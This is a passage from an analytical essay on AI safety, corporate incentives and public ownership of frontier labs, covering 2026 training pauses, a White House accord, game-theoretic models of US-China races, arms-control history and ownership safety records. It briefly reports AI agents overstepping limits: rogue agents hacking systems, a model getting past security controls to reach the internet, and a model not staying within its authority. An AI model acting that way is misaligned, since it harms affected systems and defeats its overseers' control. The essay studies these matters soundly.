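*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some of its training too. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI gave the details in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment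 and security efforts*.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most powerful models. That month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

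| Month in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Unauthorized actions by agents during tests | Several weeks |
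| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got past security controls and reached the internet | Until OpenAI was confident of better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | OpenAI gave up the October date |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Until January at least |

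These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always put profit first. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors, and they made most of the decisions while preparing to sell shares. GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example, because OpenAI had already paid to build it and gave up the sales.

But a selfish company might have made the same decisions. Businesses that let an agent into their computer systems want it to stay within its authority, so a model that exceeds that authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Four of the five decisions followed a failure the company had already seen.

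The delay in November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, is harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation of models. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

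The sacrifice was fairly small, though. A six-week delay is short, and Anthropic kept running smaller experiments that would make up some of the lost time. It announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already secured the money from the sale. Nobody outside the company can force it to keep waiting.

Lotz reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on more capable models. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total at most eight weeks.

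### Why safety can pay

A company that sells AI has ordinary commercial reasons to be careful. People harmed by its products can sue it. Customers can switch to a competitor, and many businesses will avoid a supplier whose products break into other people's computers. A bad accident could also persuade politicians to pass laws the company would oppose.

Amodei adds recruitment to this list. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages its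 rivals to develop AI faster as well as more safely.

These incentives work best for harms that are common, visible and easy to trace. Lawsuits, for example, are a weaker deterrent when negligence is hard to prove. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to people who never used the product, and they have a 1-in-5 chance of proving that the company was negligent. The company expects to pay $2 billion, so it ignores the other $8 billion of harm, even though it could afford to pay for all of it. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety.

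Customers and recruits also cannot see that a laboratory has, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster next year, though they can see that an AI agent has broken into a company. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to make a laboratory pause after an embarrassing incident than before a catastrophe.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued for "pacing", by which he meant slowing progress, without stopping training, so that there was enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to check them. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave.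 He now argued that an extra year or two of work on the current models could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

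Rivals' replies were friendly but mostly vague. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit xAI to anything, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI.

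Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold China back. In this case the private companies asked for more caution than either government wanted, which counts against the view that a state owner would be more careful.

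Some critics thought that Amodei was marketing Anthropic before its share sale, or that the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Neither criticism shows that he is wrong about the danger. But the companies' support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that they put safety above profit, because the leaders keep their lead if everyone slows down equally. In Gan's model, even selfish labs do better under a common rule than in a race, so selfish companies would ask for one too. Slowing down alone would be much stronger evidence, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it wouldn't do so. Its delay in November went a little further than what it told investors.

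The promise about evaluators is one of the clearest cases here of a business interest getting in the way of a safety measure. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require companies to assess risks and accept testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Supporters of public ownership agree, but Amodei wants the government to regulate the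 companies and leave their owners in place.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

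1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
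4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a method that suit it.

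The accord could still do some good. An engineer who finds a fault would have a team to report it to, and directors who had read an auditor's warning would find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But signing required little change from the major companies, because they already tested their models. The accord also let each company's board, which the present owners mostly choose, decide what to do about a bad report. A public owner with most of the seats could respond to the same report differently.

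### The missing comparison

No state-owned laboratory is building models as powerful as those of the leading companies, so we can't compare the two to find out whether profit makes developers careless. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders note, but none of them is at the frontier. They may well be more careful than OpenAI, but their models also pose much less risk, and they have no lead to protect.

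OpenAI's early history is the nearest available evidence of how a frontier AI company behaves without shareholders. It was a pure non-profit from 2015 to 2019, yet it still raced other developers. Altman had written to Musk in 2015 that if someone was going to build powerful AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power to stay at the frontier. Its wish to compete therefore came before its need for profit and helped cause it.

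Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that Google was seeking profit, so the profit motive may have started the race even if OpenAI didn't share it. They can also point out that OpenAI was more cautious in one respect while it was a non-profit. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, after setting up the subsidiary. However, OpenAI said at the time of the release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the change of structure may not have affected the decision.

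The events of November 2023 also support their case. The non-profit's board still controlled OpenAI, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a lot to lose. Loyalty to Altman and doubts about the board also mattered. The board had the legal power to choose the company's leader but couldn't enforce its choice because the staff were free to leave. A government that took over a laboratory could have the same trouble with its researchers.

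## Races between firms and races between states

Critics of nationalization often warn that it would replace a race between companies with a worse one between states. A government may be even more averse to losing than a company is, and it can use military force.

If the US government took over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and put them under the Pentagon, officials in Beijing would see the three businesses as a weapons programme. They might respond by merging China's own AI developers, as Hadshar and Davidson warn, and giving the merged developer priority access to the country's chips. American intelligence agencies would tell the president about the merger. After that, anyone in Washington who wanted three more months of testing would have to explain why it was safe to give China that time.

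But governments, unlike companies, can also sign treaties. Anthropic can stop training, but it can't make Alibaba stop, and competition law may keep it from agreeing to a joint pause even with OpenAI. Two governments could agree to stop, punish any developer that disobeyed, and send inspectors to each other's data centres. The inspectors would have less to check if each country had a couple of large sites instead of dozens that also ran chatbots.

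### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The case for racing assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that anyone who believes them should oppose a race.

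They first argue that an American project could provoke war. If ASI could disable China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished, through a cyberattack, a limited strike on data centres or even a small nuclear weapon. America could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not have noticed how important ASI is, but then the two countries would not be racing. America might keep the project secret, but it would use too much electricity and too many well-known researchers to hide. Or China might think it could win, but that requires a race so close that America has no lead to use for safety work.

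That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs America to have a big lead, because a big lead would provoke an attack. Better security would protect the lead by stopping China from stealing the project's results, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be disastrous. They also argue that such a system would probably have improved very quickly, since slower progress would have given other countries time to catch up or intervene. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to adapt their methods of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

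Even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) under human control could end American democracy, because whoever ran a system stronger than China's army would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and the police. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how courts could enforce a ruling against them.

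This argument works well against someone who firmly holds both assumptions, but officials may only half-believe them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. That makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes leaders careless about losing control of AI. A government could fund a crash programme out of a general fear of China without having the specific fears that would make it stop.

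The argument also applies to private developers. If ASI would let America disarm China, Chinese leaders should fear it in OpenAI's hands too, since Washington could take it over in a crisis. The Pentagon was using Claude in 2025, long before anyone in government proposed buying Anthropic. The danger would exist before nationalization, though nationalization would remove any remaining doubt in Beijing about the technology's purpose.

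### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think ASI creates a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. Many people think a race is inevitable because they picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Gan (2026) also models two countries in a prisoner's dilemma in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to his paper on racing companies. The table shows what one country gets in each game. The scales differ, so only the order within a column matters.

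| Outcome | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| This country races and its rival holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1.0 |
| This country holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0.6 |

In both games, racing is the better choice if the rival races. If the rival holds back, racing is still better in the prisoner's dilemma, where it yields 3.2 and restraint yields 2.5, but it is much worse in the trust dilemma, where it yields 2 and restraint yields 10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in the trust dilemma as long as each side expects it to last.

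Neither side needs to be very sure that the other will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the 11% depends on illustrative payoffs they chose. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

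Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how bad it would be to win alone. In Gan's game, survival is worth 1 to a country and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one races alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that races alone therefore gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, compared with 2.5 if both pause. If the 20% is raised above 34% and the other values stay the same, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint, and Gan's prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Two governments would therefore be tempted to cheat on a pause if they thought racing alone carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, but not if they thought the chance was 40%.

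### Leaders and citizens

These games treat a country as one person. One of the three dangers meant to deter America from racing is that ASI would make presidents too powerful, but a president who would control it may not mind. Leaders may also care less than citizens about the difference between defeat and extinction. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America doesn't. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will build it. A citizen who thinks extinction is three times as bad would prefer that it didn't, provided that most of the 20% is the risk of domination rather than loss of control.

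Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, note that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to an enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that, for the same reason, officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

Company bosses also have unusual preferences, but a chief executive who loses the race still has personal wealth and a country to live in.

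### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the gloomier conclusion that once a race has begun, the prospect of a worse disaster may not persuade states to wait. Suppose two states are about to deploy AGI, and there is a 30% chance of ruining both of them whoever goes first. The state that deploys first has a 70% chance of the prize, while the one that waits gets no prize and faces the same risk of ruin. Making the ruin ten times worse hurts both options equally, so it doesn't change the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

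RAND researchers found in 2025 that a large enough danger could make restraint stable. According to Tan, the results differ because RAND modelled each side's decision whether to enter a race, before one had started. If so, a government that wants an agreement should seek it before starting a crash programme.

Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If waiting persuades the rival to wait, or gives researchers time to reduce the 30%, the size of the disaster matters again.

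Tan would make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and would have the winner share the prize through a windfall clause. Liability also works better on companies than on states, because an American court can make a company pay, but no court can make the American or Chinese government pay. Two governments could still share the prize by treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that threats could hold back a race between states even without much trust. In their view, a state close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to sabotage it. Rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack it with malware and, if all that failed, bomb its data centres. Since each side knows this,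 neither should dare to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would see it coming and act before it succeeded.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is believable, because cyberattacks might not do enough damage and China and America seem unlikely to bomb a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but that would be a bad time to find out whether the threat was serious.

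If the threat did work, a centralized project would be easier to deter than several companies, because a rival could cripple it by hitting one or two places. This concentration also makes it a more tempting target in a crisis, since a dozen data centres in different states are much harder to disable in one night.

### The bomb and the missile gap

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd, who feared a German atomic bomb, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to act. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. American intelligence officers learned how little it had done when they found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month, and seems to have been the only scientist to quit because Germany was not building a bomb. He wrote later that his colleagues stayed out of curiosity,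 to help end the war with Japan, or because they worried about their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

In *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), Belfield compares Szilárd with Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the threat from Soviet missiles at RAND in the late 1950s. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union had a growing lead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles. The United States had about 40, but Kennedy's government still ordered 1,000 of a new type. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. According to AI Frontiers, Kennedy put the chance that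 the crisis would end in nuclear war at between 1 in 3 and even.

Companies misjudge their rivals too, but they can usually correct the mistake within months by trying the rival's product. Governments have more trouble doing so because their rivals hide their weapons. The bomb project and the missile build-up also continued after officials learned they had misjudged their rivals, because they had found other reasons to go on. This is the best historical evidence that a state race would be harder to stop than a commercial one, but two cases don't prove much, and the American government was at war during one of them.

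### Treaties that failed and treaties that held

Governments once tried to use public ownership to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee thought inspectors could never keep up with plants run by individual countries. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, the discovery of one run by a country would prove that the country was cheating.

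In June Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations. His plan removed the veto over punishing countries that cheated and let America keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first and refused to lose its veto. It already had its own bomb programme, and tested a weapon in 1949. Rendall and colleagues think an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the same obstacles. Beijing would be just as suspicious of an American proposal that locked in America's lead.

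Other agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union did work. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, and within four years they had destroyed 2,692 while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. By contrast, the Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which had no inspections.

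Governments owned those missiles, but a government can apply a treaty to an industry without owning it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires member states to pass laws that bind private chemical companies, and international inspectors visit the companies' plants. America could likewise sign a treaty that limited AI training and enforce it on OpenAI without owning any of the company. So the ability to make treaties is a reason to involve governments, but only a weak reason for public ownership.

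The claim that fewer sites are easier to inspect gives public ownership a bit more support. Katzke and Futerman cite political scientists who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Arms control works best for technology that inspectors can tell apart from civilian equipment and that a country hasn't built into many other systems. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would qualify because it would need its own enormous data centres. A government project on a separate site might also qualify. Private developers are harder to inspect because they can use the same chips to serve customers and to train the next model.

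*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system of restraint that would combine limits on training with hardware in fewer places, restrictions on research and international checks. Governments could order companies to move their chips without buying the companies. But counting chips might not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments could check that scientists aren't doing forbidden work. That work might include research on how to train a model across many scattered sites, since this would help a cheat avoid inspectors.

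### How long a verified pause could last

Gan calculates how long two countries would keep to a pause that each could verify. In his main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes. He adds a foreign rival to the dangerous scenario from his earlier paper. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months and keep doing safety research, the chance falls to 27%, or to 7% if the pause lasts 24 months. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes.

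Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. A country that keeps to the agreement gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, but 1.0 if its rival finds out and restarts. A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to make cheating worth less, on average, than keeping to the agreement.

But the agreement gets weaker with time. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, both countries would pay for enough inspections for 18.9 months, and after that they would rather race.

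Gan doesn't discuss who owns the developers, but his results help to compare the arguments for and against a state project:

- If merging the developers halved the cost of inspections, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If secrecy doubled the cost, it could never start.
- If China answered with a merger that gave it as much computing power as America, it could catch up in 4.4 months even from six months behind. No agreement could start at the original inspection cost, though one could at half that cost.
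- If better security halved the rate at which China copied American methods, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

A state project might therefore make an agreement last much longer or prevent one, depending on whether it admitted inspectors and how China responded. A law requiring private developers to keep their chips in fewer, better-guarded places could bring some of the same benefits.

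Gan chose the values behind these dates and doesn't claim to predict how long a treaty would last. His model also counts only the money that inspections cost. It leaves out the loss of secrets, which may be the main reason arms control is rare.

### Which race is driving development now

American developers often talk about China, but the timing of their launches suggests that they watch each other more closely. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, and OpenAI's founders had first worried about Google. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if politicians believe the story. Some of the people repeating it may be sincere, as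 Szilárd was.

American policy has been inconsistent. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but Rendall and colleagues note that it has also repeatedly loosened limits on selling advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. This suggests the administration does not believe that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, since the chips would help China build it.

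China has a mix of public and private developers. The state backs laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and city governments have invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The central government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry in 2024 and one of 60 billion yuan for AI in early 2025. But private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba built many of the country's best-known models, and several of them give their models away. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. That looks more like an attempt to win markets and modernize the economy than a Manhattan Project.

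Rendall and colleagues add that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". The last phrase matters because a secret programme would leave little public evidence. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence, so the ambition exists in China even if the state hasn't adopted it.

Commercial rivalry seems to be the main reason developers move fast, while rivalry with China is the main reason politicians give for not slowing them down. An American state project would reduce commercial rivalry but intensify rivalry with China, and it could persuade Beijing to start the programme that Americans already fear.

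### The dialogue with China

On September 25, 2026, after a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China announced both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that the two countries would keep competing.

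After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI act by itself in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden had covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But on the same day Trump told other leaders at the summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't let anyone control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

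None of these announcements limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres, so they fall far short of the agreement Gan models. But they show that the two governments can make promises about AI while private companies build most of it. Ownership may matter most for the incident channel. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, the White House could warn Beijing only after hearing from the company. A government that owned the company might hear sooner, but it would also have more reason not to warn Beijing.

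## Safety records of public and private owners

There is no state-owned frontier laboratory to compare with OpenAI, so the best evidence on how ownership affects safety comes from other industries. Public and private owners both run prisons, power plants, hospitals and water systems, where neglecting precautions can kill people. Neither kind of owner is consistently safer. Safety depends a lot on whether outsiders can detect an owner's carelessness and punish it.

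### What a contract leaves out

A government that wants a prison can run it with its own staff or pay a company to run it. If a contract could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could hold its staff or the company to the same terms. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies what happens when a contract can't cover everything. It is easy to require 120 hours of training for new guards, for example, but very hard to list every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides what the contract leaves open. A regulation can play the same role as the contract, so the paper's model also applies to companies that the state regulates.

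In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, and into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission, keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage to quality. The owner earns money from better quality only by negotiating a new price with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so for cost cuts they bargain over the savings minus the damage. The manager usually gets less than half of any gain, because the government can hire someone else to carry out part of the idea.

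Let e be the effort that goes into cutting costs, c(e) the savings and b(e) the damage to quality. Let i be the effort that goes into improving quality and β(i) the benefit. The share of the gains that the government can't get without its present manager is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Then:

- The private owner maximizes c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.
- The public manager maximizes (λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.
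- Society would want to maximize c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private owner doesn't count the damage from cost cutting, b(e), and so cuts costs too much. A public manager counts the damage but gets only a fraction of every gain, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Private owners also put too little effort into improving quality, but at least as much as public managers do.

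Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Effort e saves 20√e, effort i produces 16√i of extra quality, λ is one half, and each dollar saved causes 80 cents of damage.

| | Private owner | Public manager | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 100 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Money saved | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Damage to quality | 160 | 8 | 32 |
| Effort on improving quality | 16 | 4 | 64 |
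| Value of the improvements | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Net benefit to society | −12 | about 30 | 68 |

The public manager makes little effort but does much less harm than the private owner. If each dollar saved did only 20 cents of damage, the private owner would produce a net benefit of 108 and the public manager 56. In this example, public ownership has the higher net benefit once a dollar saved does more than about 56 cents of damage.

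The case for public ownership is strongest when cutting costs does a lot of damage and new ideas about quality would bring little benefit, or when public employees have good reasons to pursue those ideas. Hart and colleagues think private companies should make weapons, because innovation matters a lot and a government can test a weapon against a specification. But they want armed forces and nuclear stockpiles to stay public. A government can fire a general it suspects of treason, whereas it might have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting against it.

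Frontier AI has features of both. A skipped test might save a developer a million dollars and put billions at risk. The model rules out cost cuts that do more damage than they save, so it understates the case for public ownership here. But better methods of controlling AI are improvements in quality, and public managers in the model put the least effort into those. The basic version also assumes a government that cares about everyone else in society, which critics of state ownership dispute.

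Hart and colleagues had little evidence on prisons. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. Tennessee's government still rated all three highly and thought differences in reporting might explain the gap. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to hold immigrants awaiting deportation, partly by planning to pay its staff less. It hired former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

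ESMOR had also told its guards not to share information with the immigration officers who worked on the site. AI companies could similarly withhold information from the outside evaluators that Amodei proposes to put inside them.

### Reactors and nursing homes

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. Most of the sellers also had private shareholders, but state regulators set their prices to let them recover their costs. The sales therefore strengthened the profit motive without replacing public owners with private ones. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

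Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety seemed to improve at reactors that were sold. She compared the change at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that weren't sold, so industry-wide improvements cancel out. In an earlier version, part of *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), the sales led to 17% fewer unplanned shutdowns and power changes, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator. Workers' average exposure to radiation fell by 18%. The estimates for accidents are imprecise because accidents are rare, but she could rule out even a moderate increase.

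Her explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money. Nuclear plants cost little to run once built, so their owners give up a large profit every day a reactor is shut down. A regulated utility could pass some of that cost on to its customers, but the new owners couldn't, so they had a good reason to maintain their equipment. They also produced more electricity.

The improvement may be smaller than she thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in her data and methods and found a much weaker effect on unplanned shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's results still give no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but these results may not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling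 the Atom*, found that similar reforms around the world had widely varying effects on how reliably nuclear plants ran, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller failures. She also thinks her result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs. Similarly, managers of an AI company whose model will be out of date in months have less reason to fix a slow-developing fault than the owner of a reactor that will run for another 20 years.

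Nursing homes have a worse record with profit-seeking owners. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, usually aiming to sell them at a profit within several years. Their share of America's skilled nursing facilities rose from less than 1% in 2005 to 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11%, or about 11 more deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. Nurse staffing and compliance with standards of care also fell.

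A simple comparison of death rates would be misleading, because the homes that private equity bought took in healthier patients. To deal with this problem, an earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), compared the same homes before and after a purchase and used how far patients lived from a private equity home. People tend to choose a home nearby, so this distance affects where they go but probably not how ill they are. The 11% increase strictly applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance. The 2021 version estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years.

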